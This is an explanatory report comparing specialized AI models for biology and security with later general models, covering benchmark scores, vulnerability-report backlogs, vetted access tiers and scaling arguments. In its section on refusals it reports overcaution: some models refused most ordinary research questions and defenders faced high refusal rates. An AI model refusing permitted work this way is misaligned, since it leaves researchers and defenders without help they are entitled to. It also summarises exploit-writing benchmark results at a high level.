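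For projects with few maintainers, a model that finds twice as many flaws may therefore add little for now. A model that raises fewer false alarms, ranks flaws correctly and supplies working patches would be more useful, even if it found nothing new. Cloudflare's later stages therefore deserve as much attention as its hunters. Cloudflare describes its patching agent as the youngest and slowest part of the system, and the company's bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to reviewing and merging fixes.

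Better vulnerability-finding systems are more useful to organizations that can repair their own code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim to have made that many repairs in its own systems, far more than the 629 known patches in open-source projects. The two totals may count very different kinds of problem, but a company can at least assign its own staff to make repairs.

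An unpatched flaw also becomes more dangerous as vulnerability-finding systems improve, because someone else is more likely to discover it. Findings that Anthropic's ledger marked as duplicates rose from two in September to well over 1,600 in November. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Attackers can look for flaws too, although VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws it had traced to Anthropic.

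Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this rediscovery as the reason for a shorter deadline. From January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publicly discloses a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. The change may push some projects to act sooner, but it does not give them more people to fix the flaws. Anthropic plans to include a patch or workaround where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports.

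Checking findings more carefully before reporting them may also help. Cornelißen runs his own small AI-assisted search, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with evidence the maintainer can reproduce. He says the projects have fixed 80% of them. That is far above the rate for Anthropic's reports, but checking 37,966 findings as carefully would require many more reviewers.

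## GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5-Cyber against the general models that followed

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its general model from April 2026, further in biology to make GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and in security to make GPT-5.5-Cyber, rather than leaving the expertise to a harness. The full versions of both came out in June. OpenAI then released two new general models, GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra by September.

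This comparison has fewer confounding differences than most because both variants have a known base and OpenAI made all the models. But OpenAI also ran almost all the tests, built several of them, and changed some between releases. It sells both specialized and general models, so it has little reason to favor either, but it does have a reason to show that each release beats the last.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind

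OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented the first version in April. According to the June version's system card, OpenAI made that version by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data. Unlike GPT-5.5, it was also trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. A higher score than GPT-5.5's could therefore come from greater skill in biology or from fewer refusals. Outside biology, the two models are about equally capable.

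Rosalind, which OpenAI did not train specifically on virology, scored below GPT-5.5 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It also did worse on virology than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer. Rosalind was significantly worse than Ledidi, a free specialized method, at designing DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to, so it does not replace the sequence tools described earlier.

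### Gains over GPT-5.5

The table gives the June results in percent, from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* and the LifeSciBench paper.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench, pass rate | Open-ended research tasks | 25.7 | 36.1 |
| LifeSciBench, average score | The same tasks, with partial credit | 51.9 | 57.6 |
| LabWorkBench | Link changes in a lab procedure to their results | 55.8 | 63.2 |
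| MedChemBench | Read chemical structures, predict potency and toxicity, plan syntheses | 25.1 | 27.5 |
| GeneBench | Carry out long analyses of genomic data | 20.4 | 21.6 |

Rosalind also used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on the last three tests. It used 31% fewer on GeneBench, which may matter more to a laboratory than the one-point gain in accuracy.

LifeSciBench consists of 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues describe a task that uses gene-activity data from a cervical tumor. The model has to group the measured spots by cell type and recommend one or two targeted drugs. A scoring guide awards points for steps such as recognizing that two of the groups are tumor (10 points) and naming a suitable drug target (5 points). A model's average score is the share of available points it earns, and its pass rate is the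 share of tasks on which it earns at least 70% of the points.

A small improvement in scores can raise the pass rate a lot. A model that scores 68% on every task, just below the passing threshold, has a pass rate of zero. If it scores four points higher on every task, its pass rate is 100%. Rosalind's average score was 5.7 points higher than GPT-5.5's and its pass rate was 10.4 points higher, presumably because many of GPT-5.5's answers were just below the threshold.

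The gain was uneven. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that the pass rate on connecting laboratory findings to patients rose from 36.8% to 57.7%. There was almost no improvement on tasks that require exact products, such as a DNA construct. Rosalind led GPT-5.5 by 15 points on text-only tasks but by six on tasks with attached files or web links, which are closer to a scientist's ordinary work.

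Fewer refusals probably explain little of this, because the largest gains did not come on requests to design biological sequences, where a cautious model is most likely to decline. A bigger concern is that OpenAI uses LifeSciBench to guide development, so it may have tuned Rosalind toward the kind of answer the scoring guides reward. Most of the benchmark's researchers work for OpenAI, which they disclose.

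### Sol and Astra on the biology tests

Sol scored 59.9% on LifeSciBench and Astra 60.3%. These are almost certainly average scores rather than pass rates. In the same row as Sol's score, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 50.4%, which is close to GPT-5.5's average score in June (51.9%) and far from its pass rate (25.7%). Sol's score should therefore be compared with Rosalind's average of 57.6%, which puts Sol 2.3 points ahead. Comparing it with Rosalind's pass rate of 36.1% would inflate the lead to about 24 points.

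The next table shows the scores by the date on which OpenAI published them. The September figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Published | Model | LifeSciBench, average score | MedChemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 | 51.9 | 25.1 |
| June | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 57.6 | 27.5 |
| July | GPT-5.5 | 50.4 | 35.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9 | 48.3 |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9 | 47.4 |
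| September | GPT-6 Astra | 60.3 | 49.3 |

GPT-5.5's LifeSciBench score fell by 1.5 points between June and July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI retests older models on recent snapshots, which can shift their scores slightly. The test may also have changed, since a footnote in the Astra announcement calls it "LifeSciBench Gold v1". Comparing each model with the GPT-5.5 score published alongside it avoids most of this problem. Rosalind scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-5.5 in that comparison, and Sol scored 9.5 points higher.

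Sol therefore at least matched Rosalind on LifeSciBench about five weeks after Rosalind's system card appeared. GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's cheaper general model, scored 56.0%, which is 5.6 points above GPT-5.5. Biology training had given Rosalind almost exactly the same gain. Astra scored 0.4 points higher than Sol, a negligible difference.

GPT-5.5's MedChemBench score rose from 25.1% to 35.5% in about a month, far too much for a new snapshot of the same model, so OpenAI probably changed the questions, the grading or the amount of computation allowed. Rosalind's 27.5% and Sol's 48.3% are therefore probably not directly comparable. But Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 12.8 points in July, while Rosalind had beaten it by only 2.4 in June. Even if Rosalind's score had risen in the same proportion as GPT-5.5's, it would have reached only about 39%. Sol very probably outperformed Rosalind here too, and by more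 than on LifeSciBench. Terra did no better than GPT-5.5 on this test.

GeneBench scores cannot be used to compare Rosalind with the later models, because OpenAI tested those models on a different benchmark, GeneBench-Pro. *GeneBench-Pro* keeps 100 problems from GeneBench, 54 of them significantly redesigned, and adds 29 new ones, for a total of 129. GPT-5.5 scored 20.4% on GeneBench and 12% on GeneBench-Pro. Sol scored 28.7% on GeneBench-Pro in July, and Astra later scored 37.1%, but OpenAI did not list Rosalind in either comparison. OpenAI also left LabWorkBench out of both announcements, so Rosalind's seven-point lead on that benchmark may still stand.

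Some outside evidence also points to general progress in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol outperformed every model the group had previously tested on three of its four benchmarks for knowledge of biology and laboratory work. Rosalind's clearest gains, however, were in judgment and explanation.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and June

The first GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview, was hardly more skilled than the general model GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) says the company trained it mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. Positive Technologies' *OpenAI released a comparison of GPT‑5.5 model versions for cybersecurity tasks* (2026) gives the preview's score as 81.9%, apparently on the CyberGym benchmark, where GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

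Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, still thought the preview was more useful for practical work such as finding bugs and testing patches, according to Grainger College of Engineering's *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026). He considered this more important than benchmark gains. If OpenAI's account of the training is right, most of that usefulness came from GPT-5.5 itself and the looser refusal rules.

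The full version, which came out on June 22, did have more skill. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks:

- CyberGym gives the model a known vulnerability to reproduce in a working copy of the software. The score rose from 81.8% to 85.6%.
- ExploitGym tests whether the model can turn a known vulnerability into an attack that runs unauthorized code. The score rose from 25.95% to 39.5%.
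- SEC-bench Pro requires the model to find vulnerabilities in complex software and prove that they exist. The score rose from 63.1% to 69.8%.

CyberGym, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym all reward some attack skill. The first two are reasonably close to defensive work, because defenders also need to reproduce flaws. ExploitGym is further from it, because it covers only exploitation. Security training helped most on ExploitGym. None of these benchmarks measures patch quality.

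Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* puts Mythos 5, a rival general model, at 83.8% on CyberGym, two points above GPT-5.5 and about two below GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### Sol and Astra on the security tests

The problem of shifting scores is even worse in security. The September ExploitGym tests had no time limit, while the July test of Sol allowed six hours.

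| Published | Model | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95 | 63.1 |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5 | 69.8 |
| July | GPT-5.5 | 15.1 | 45.8 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.7 | 71.2 |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3 | 79.1 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4 | 85.4 |

Taken at face value, the scores show that Sol passed GPT-5.5-Cyber on SEC-bench Pro after 17 days but was still behind it on ExploitGym, where Astra was the first general model to pass it. The SEC-bench Pro result is probably right. GPT-5.5 scored 17 points lower on that benchmark in July than in June, which suggests that the July test was harder or that OpenAI ran it under tighter limits. Sol still scored 1.4 points higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber had in June, so its real lead is probably larger.

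The second half is doubtful, because GPT-5.5's ExploitGym score also fell, by almost 11 points. Security training had multiplied GPT-5.5's June score by about 1.5. In July, with two hours for each task, Sol scored 24.9%, about 1.6 times GPT-5.5's 15.1%. A rough comparison of these ratios puts Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber about level.

Later results confirm that the June figures are on a different scale. In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security version of Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that it beat both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on a new internal version of ExploitGym. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives GPT-5.6-Cyber's score as 32.1%, below GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% in June. Both statements can be true only if the test had changed. OpenAI's launch announcements give no CyberGym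 score for Sol or Astra, so the third June benchmark has no later comparison.

The August post is more useful than the launch tables because OpenAI ran the general and tuned models side by side. In one internal test, the model searches a repository that contains a known vulnerability and earns points for finding serious flaws, proving them and writing a good report. This is closer to a defender's job than ExploitGym. Sol beat both GPT-5.5-Cyber and the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber on this test. OpenAI attributes the GPT-5.6-Cyber result to that model's reports, which were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

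GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol in another internal test, in which models had to find previously unknown flaws with the greatest possible impact and assess their severity accurately. But Sol came first on ExploitBench, where models must turn a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a full attack. Allowing the models 600 turns instead of 300 narrowed the gap. Security training improved some skills and left others slightly worse, at least under the usual turn limit.

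### Cyber skill as a by-product

The UK AI Security Institute believes that models are gaining cyber skill as a by-product of general progress. If so, a developer that wants a better security model may get more from its next general model than from security training on the current one.

OpenAI's risk ratings support this. The general model Astra reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework, while GPT-5.6-Cyber did not, despite its extra security training. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability.

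ExploitGym results show a similar pattern, though OpenAI may not have used the same settings each time. Sol scored 30.3% and its security version 32.1%. The next general model, Astra, scored 42.4%. GPT-6 Cyber, the security version of Astra that OpenAI released on November 5, scored 48.5%. Astra scored about 12 points higher than Sol, while security training added about two points to Sol and six to Astra. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, a general model, scored 30.4% in OpenAI's September comparison, about the same as Sol.

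Some of the general models' gains on known flaws may come from having seen those flaws in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from 20 Chrome vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Sol scored 5.5% on the new version, or 11.5% with fewer limits, so Astra's lead was large even on recent flaws. Some of the 20 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions.

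The skill may still have come from security training, since a general model's training can include a lot of security work and the GPT-5.6 system card describes its training data only in broad terms. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security, which is better evidence that the skill can be a by-product of general training. The distinction matters less to a defender choosing between models, because a newer general model brought the improvement either way.

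GPT-6 Cyber also shows that tuning is still worthwhile. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* calls the model "a major leap in security research". According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's figures, it found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity and built working attacks for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for Sol using the same harness. The comparison with Sol reflects both a new general model and security training, so it cannot show how much the training added. OpenAI would need to report Astra's own result to separate the two.

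### Refusals and vetted access

A capable model does not help a defender if it refuses the task. OpenAI left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its comparisons on LifeSciBench, MedChemBench and GeneBench-Pro because the two models refused most of the questions. Fable 5.1 had the highest score in the Astra announcement on a broad index of intelligence, 65.7 against Astra's 61.2, but a drug researcher could still have got more help from Rosalind, a weaker model overall.

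These were mostly ordinary research questions. Liu and colleagues say they excluded or restricted content that could create biological safety risks, so dangerous requests cannot explain all of Fable's refusals. OpenAI has a commercial interest in pointing out the refusals, but it had already cited them in July as its reason for leaving Fable 5 out of a GeneBench-Pro comparison. Citing refusals is also fairer than counting them as wrong answers.

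In security, too, Axios reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across frontier models. For its ExploitGym comparison, OpenAI used Anthropic's Mythos, which it describes as Fable with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives vetted defenders looser rules. In May it had three levels, which OpenAI illustrated with a published flaw in React, a library for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of the flaw. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one but refused to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused neither task. OpenAI recommended the middle level, which uses the general model, for most defenders.

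In August OpenAI renamed the levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outside filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red also gives them the models trained for security. OpenAI measured how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a system.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
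|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The test measures willingness more than skill. Removing the outside filters raised Sol's completion rate by only half a point, so almost all of its refusals must come from its own training. GPT-5.5-Cyber was more useful to a defender than Sol for this kind of work, even though Sol scored higher on SEC-bench Pro. However, the requests were at the extreme end of security work, and some would also be useful to a thief. One was for a tool to bypass a Mac's password store and decrypt browser cookies, the kind of tool most defenders rarely need.

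The general models' greater skill has also led to tighter restrictions on their use. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and admits that they get in the way of some legitimate users. At launch, Astra would review code and write patches but refused to create proof-of-concept attacks. This would have made it hard to use in Cloudflare's harness, which accepts a finding only with a test that triggers the flaw. OpenAI promised vetted defenders looser rules within weeks. As general models improve, a variant like GPT-5.5-Cyber can therefore lose its advantage in skill while its permissions become more valuable.

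A developer can grant those permissions without training a specialized model, as OpenAI did with the middle level of trusted access. For the most advanced requests, OpenAI needed further training because Sol refused them even without the filters. But that training can be limited to reducing refusals, as it mostly was for the May preview.

### Rosalind Biodefense

In biology, OpenAI's main safeguard is vetting. Applicants for Rosalind have to show that they do legitimate research, have a credible use for the model and can control who uses it. OpenAI then watches for misuse and can withdraw access, but Rosalind has no automatic monitor that blocks unsafe answers as the model writes them.

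R&D World reports that Rosalind Biodefense launched on May 29, 2026. According to prg-sh, a page of personal notes on AI products, the program gives free access to government, academic and nonprofit teams working on pandemic preparedness. The system card describes a separate access route for government bodies, for uses such as assessing biological threats and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments.

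The published tests give only indirect evidence of how much Rosalind helps with this. They focus more on drug discovery, and Rosalind scored below its base model on only one test, which covered virology, a central subject in pandemic preparedness. GPT-5.5 Pro, which has a larger computing budget, might be the better choice for a virologist if it answers their questions, but Rosalind could still be more useful to a team whose questions a general model refuses.

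Sol's higher scores are also inconclusive, because a biologist without special access may get worse results from Sol than the 59.9% it scored. OpenAI ran its tests in a research setting or through its API, and notes that the public product can respond somewhat differently. The GPT-5.6 system card describes classifiers that can stop an answer on a sensitive subject while Sol is writing it.

Rosalind left its research preview in September, and OpenAI promised eligible organizations access to each later version. If OpenAI trained a version from Sol or Astra, testing it and its base model on the same questions would show whether biology training still improves a stronger general model.

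Vetting also limits how many defenders benefit. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concern about misuse. OpenAI plans to extend it to everyone with Daybreak Red access, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source project would still have to apply and pass the checks.

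## What decides whether a specialized model keeps pace

Specialized models built mainly by training on more of a field's text have usually fallen behind newer general models within months, at least where someone has compared them. Specialized models that use other kinds of data have kept up for longer.

The table covers the seven cases, with two rows each for three of them. The protein row comes from PG-LLM, a benchmark in which thirteen general models ranked protein variants without tools. The best general model beat most predictors that use only a protein's sequence, but not the leading specialized predictor (results summarized in Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026, *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*).

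| Specialized system | General model it met | Who led, and by how much | How long the specialist led | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT, trained from scratch | GPT-4 | GPT-4 on four of five finance tests, by 4 to 35 points | Never | Queen's University and J.P. Morgan |
| Med-PaLM 2, tuned for medicine | GPT-4 with Medprompt | GPT-4, by 3.7 points on MedQA | About six months | Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI |
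| OpenEvidence, a clinical product | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | General models, by 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale of 1 to 4 | Never | NYU Langone and the University of Texas |
| OpenEvidence, in a second study | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenEvidence, which won far more comparisons on accuracy than it lost (+24.7) | Ahead when tested | Outside researchers, with a survey OpenEvidence ran and paid for |
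| Protein variant predictors | Thirteen general models | The best specialized predictor | Ahead when tested | PG-LLM's developers |
| CyberPal 2.0, a small security model | gpt-oss-120B | CyberPal, by 7 points at naming the weakness behind a flaw | Unknown, since IBM did not test GPT-5 | IBM, its developer |
| Cheap general models, shown the faulty code | Claude Mythos Preview | No direct test, but all eight explained the easier of two bugs | Unknown | AISLE, which builds a security harness |
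| Semgrep's harness running GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 alone, then Claude Opus 5 alone | The harness, by 41 points over GPT-5.5; Opus 5 later scored 5 points above it or 10 below | Two months, or still ahead, depending on which Opus 5 score is right | Semgrep, which sells the harness |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5, tuned for biology | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol, by 2 points on LifeSciBench | About five weeks | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, tuned for security | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol, by 1 point on SEC-bench Pro | 17 days | OpenAI |

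The specialized models that lost their lead fastest did so partly because of when they were released. OpenAI built Rosalind and GPT-5.5-Cyber on a model from April and released them in June, only weeks before the next general model.

### What more reading adds

MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that general models often beat smaller custom-built ones once they are large enough to take in a specialty's text, images and data. Much of that text, including PubMed abstracts and vulnerability catalogs, is on the open web, so a general model's initial training probably included a lot of it.

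*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. The general model chose the right definition of a medical term 76.1% of the time and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The study also measured how much each internal component contributed to the answers, and the same four components were the most accurate in both models. Medical training seems to have changed how much weight the model gave to knowledge it already had, without changing where that knowledge was stored or adding much to it.

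Any advantage from specialization may shrink when the model can look things up. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Model graders rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than those of Gemma, its general counterpart, when both worked from memory. Neither human experts nor model graders found a significant difference when both models had the source documents. A hospital that already has a good search system may therefore gain little from a medically tuned model.

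Further training also changes a model's style faster than its knowledge. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight small Qwen models on German medical text and tested each at 18 points during training. A grading model's preference for their written answers reached 90% of its final gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens. Multiple-choice accuracy took 3.5 billion, though with so few models the difference just missed statistical significance. Clarity and engagement leveled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end. On HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight finished above the model they started from. These results are a reason to be wary of MedGemma's win from memory, which was judged only by model graders.

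Extra training on a field's text helps more where general models have seen less of that text. Doll and colleagues cite work by Malaquias Junior and colleagues, whose models specialized on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text beat the general versions at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Specializing also saved more computation as size increased. This is evidence that bigger models can still learn from a field's text. But 14 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the text was not in English, so the result may not apply to a frontier model trained further on English medical journals.

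### Skills from outside the field

General models also have skills that developers did not teach them for a specific field. For example, Medprompt raised GPT-4's scores about as much in law and accounting as in medicine, because it relied on a general ability to reason through questions.

Proteins are a harder test of this idea because a protein sequence is not ordinary text. Mungall and Joachimiak, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, took 38 enzymes and changed one amino acid that each needs to function. As a control, they made the same kind of change at a position with no known role. Claude Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of the 58 sequences with the important change as active, compared with all 58 controls, so it was evidently responding to the position of the change and not to just any change. Nobody measured the altered enzymes in a laboratory, so the test shows whether the model detected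 the important change, not whether it predicted the effect correctly.

In another test, the models had to name the families that parts of a protein belong to. Fable 5.2 named at least one correct family for 39 of 45 proteins, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 7. The researchers could not rule out that Fable had access to outside tools, and they did not run specialized annotation software for comparison.

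Training data may explain general models' skill in biology better than general intelligence does. Mungall and Joachimiak cite a report by Tu and Chen in which Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the next amino acid in a protein about as well as dedicated protein models did. Models from other companies showed little or no such ability, though some of them should have done well if broad skill were enough. Perhaps Anthropic's training data include more protein sequences. The ability is not confined to Claude, however, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon was good at spotting amino acids that had been changed.

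There is also some evidence that a model that has learned to recognize technical terms in one field can partly reuse that ability in another. Keng and Sun found that some of the components that help Llama recognize medical jargon also help it recognize jargon in materials science.

### What narrow training can damage

A language model stores many skills in the same parameters. Training on one field's text adjusts those parameters to predict that text better but does nothing to protect the other skills, which can get worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It probably explains why Cisco's security model lost about two points on a test of general knowledge, and why several medical models got worse at answering in the expected format.

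Narrow training can also distort a model's judgment within its own field. Keng and Sun asked their two models whether a term in a patient's record was jargon, meaning a word a layperson probably wouldn't understand. The general model was right 58.8% of the time and UltraMedical 53.1%. UltraMedical got 368 cases wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it called an ordinary word jargon. It was also overconfident. The gap closed when Keng and Sun adjusted the weight given to each component, so the medical training had skewed the model's judgment more than it had destroyed knowledge. This result comes from one fine-tuned model, and another team's training might not have the same effect.

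Developers can limit the loss of earlier skills during specialized training. Doll and colleagues describe research in which mixing some general text into the training preserved those skills, and they blend their own trained model with the original. *When to Adapt* (2026) tests an add-on that stores new knowledge in separate memory tables to leave the model's other skills intact. The add-on gained 2 to 4 percentage points less in the target field than LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, and it made a 4-billion-parameter model generate text about 22% more slowly.

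Forgetting is therefore more of a drawback than a barrier. Developers can easily overlook it because they mostly test a specialized model on the field they trained it for. A security model that has become slightly worse at following long instructions will still classify single functions well, and the loss will only show when someone asks it to search a whole program.

### Old base models

A specialized model is limited by the general model it is built on. In the earlier German study by Doll and colleagues, medical training raised the average score of Mistral-7B by 6.7 points. Switching to the newer Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of almost the same size, raised the average by 9.3 points.

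BioMistral, a medical model built on an early version of Mistral-7B, fared similarly. It did better than its base model in the comparisons by Jeong and colleagues, but in the German study a later general version of Mistral-7B beat it on three of four tests. BioMistral's training text was mostly English, so a test in English would have suited it better.

Developers can keep pace by repeating their specialized training on a new base model. Medical training helped Qwen2.5-7B almost as much as it had helped Mistral-7B, though it helped the larger Mistral Small less. Developers have to pay for the training again with each new base, and the gains may shrink each time. Those who build a harness instead avoid the expense of retraining.

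### Data and permissions that general models lack

The protein predictors have kept their lead largely by using related proteins and three-dimensional structure as well as sequence. *Towards A Generative Protein Evolution Machine with DPLM-Evo* (2026) reports average rank correlations on ProteinGym. Its own model reached 0.420 from sequence alone, the best method that added related proteins reached 0.479, and the best methods that used both related proteins and structure reached 0.518. These predictors are still improving. In September, *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) raised the record to 0.556 with VenusREM2. It also introduced a harness that improved all 71 model configurations tested with it, by an average of 0.068.

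PG-LLM gave the general models no structures or related sequences, so the specialist's lead in that test may come from better information rather than better use of it. A general model that can search databases and run software could get the same information or run VenusREM2.

Private data should help a specialized model keep pace for the same reason, but BloombergGPT was a weak test of this because so little of its training text came from Bloomberg's own articles. Its loss to GPT-4 is good evidence against training on public financial text, but shows little about what a bank or hospital could do with records that nobody else has.

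Legal permission to handle patient data can also keep a specialized model in use. Freudenberg and colleagues point out that OpenEvidence's compliance with US health-privacy law and Prof. Valmed's European certification let doctors enter patients' details, which they could not do with public chatbots. This advantage may not last, because according to Spichak, many hospitals are introducing assistants built on general models that vendors advertise as meeting the same US privacy rules.

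### The bitter lesson and protein models

A well-known argument in AI research predicts that specialized models will lose to general ones in the long run. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases this argument on 70 years of the field's history. Building researchers' own understanding of a problem into a system helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off. Eventually a more general method overtakes the system by using far more computation, which keeps getting cheaper. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search and learning from self-play did the same in Go two decades later, and statistical methods displaced hand-built knowledge of words and sounds in speech recognition.

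Sutton argues against writing human knowledge into a system by hand. His argument applies more directly to harnesses, such as the written procedures that helped Claude find web flaws or Semgrep's list of places to look, than to BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2, which learned from data in the same way as GPT-4. It extends to trained specialists only if performance on the field's tasks keeps rising as models and their training data grow. In that case, a company that spreads its costs over every field can afford larger models and more training data than one that serves a single field.

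Protein models at first seem to contradict that premise. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM-2 predicts the effects of mutations better with 650 million or 3 billion parameters than with 15 billion. Similarly, xTrimoPGLM does better with 3 billion parameters than with 10 or 100 billion, and ProGen3 does better with 1 or 3 billion than with 10 or 46 billion.

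The cause is the score, which compares the model's probabilities for the new and original amino acids. Larger protein models predict natural sequences better, so they give the original amino acid a higher probability. In a large enough model, that probability is close to 1 at almost every position, so nearly every mutation looks very harmful. A very small model is unsure about every position, so nearly every mutation looks harmless.

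Hou and colleagues use PTEN, a protein in which about a fifth of mutations do serious harm, to show that a larger model can be worse at predicting the effects of mutations. Predictions from the 150-million-parameter ESM-2 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with measured cell growth, while those from the 8-million and 15-billion-parameter versions were both below 0.3. Across 154 experiments, predictions were best when the model gave the original amino acids an average probability of about 0.3. For proteins in that range, ESM-2 models of every size did about equally well.

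The larger models did get better at predicting sequences, as their developers had trained them to do, but sequence prediction stopped being a good guide to which mutations are harmful. The blog post *protein lms* (arogozhnikov, 2026) suggests that scale worked for ordinary language because the training text already discusses almost any reasonable problem, with examples. Protein databases contain no such discussion. They record which sequences exist, but include little information about what would happen if one changed.

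More data may still help. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* trained protein models on yearly snapshots of a sequence database from 2011 to 2024 and found that predictions of protein function were still improving, though not with every snapshot. The test varied the data, not the model size, so it does not contradict Hou and colleagues.

The protein results refute the crude version of the lesson, that a bigger model is always better. They count less against Sutton's own version, which concerns the long run and allows specialists to lead for a while. In PG-LLM, the best general model had overtaken most sequence-only predictors even though its developer had built it for many other tasks. This roughly matches the history Sutton describes, except that the best specialists are still ahead. The fairest test would give a general model the same structures and related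 sequences that VenusREM2 uses and have both rank the same mutations.

### Many cheap tries or one expensive one

A defender with $50 to spend on finding a particular flaw can still do better with a weaker model if it is cheap enough to run many times. If each try has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

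| What the $50 buys | Chance of success per try | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty $1 tries | 0.02 | 64% |
| One $50 try | 0.5 | 50% |
| Fifty $1 tries | 0.001 | 5% |

A cheap model has to succeed in about 1.4% of tries to break even with an expensive one that succeeds half the time. A cheap model that succeeds once in 50 tries therefore beats the expensive one, while an equally cheap model that succeeds once in 1,000 is nearly useless. Small differences in a low success rate matter a great deal, and most benchmarks are too small to measure them.

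The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but real models have blind spots that repeated runs don't remove. Suppose the cheap model averages 2% per try because it can never find half of the flaws and finds each of the others 4% of the time. Fifty tries would find 87% of the others, or about 43% of all the flaws, and the expensive model would then be the better choice. Results on Semgrep's hardest repository, where all five models missed most of the same flaws, suggest that such blind spots occur in practice.

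The calculation also assumes a cheap way to recognize a successful answer. If a person has to spend $5 worth of time checking each answer, $50 covers only eight tries with the cheap model, and the chance of success falls to 15%. The expensive model's answer needs one check, for a total of $55.

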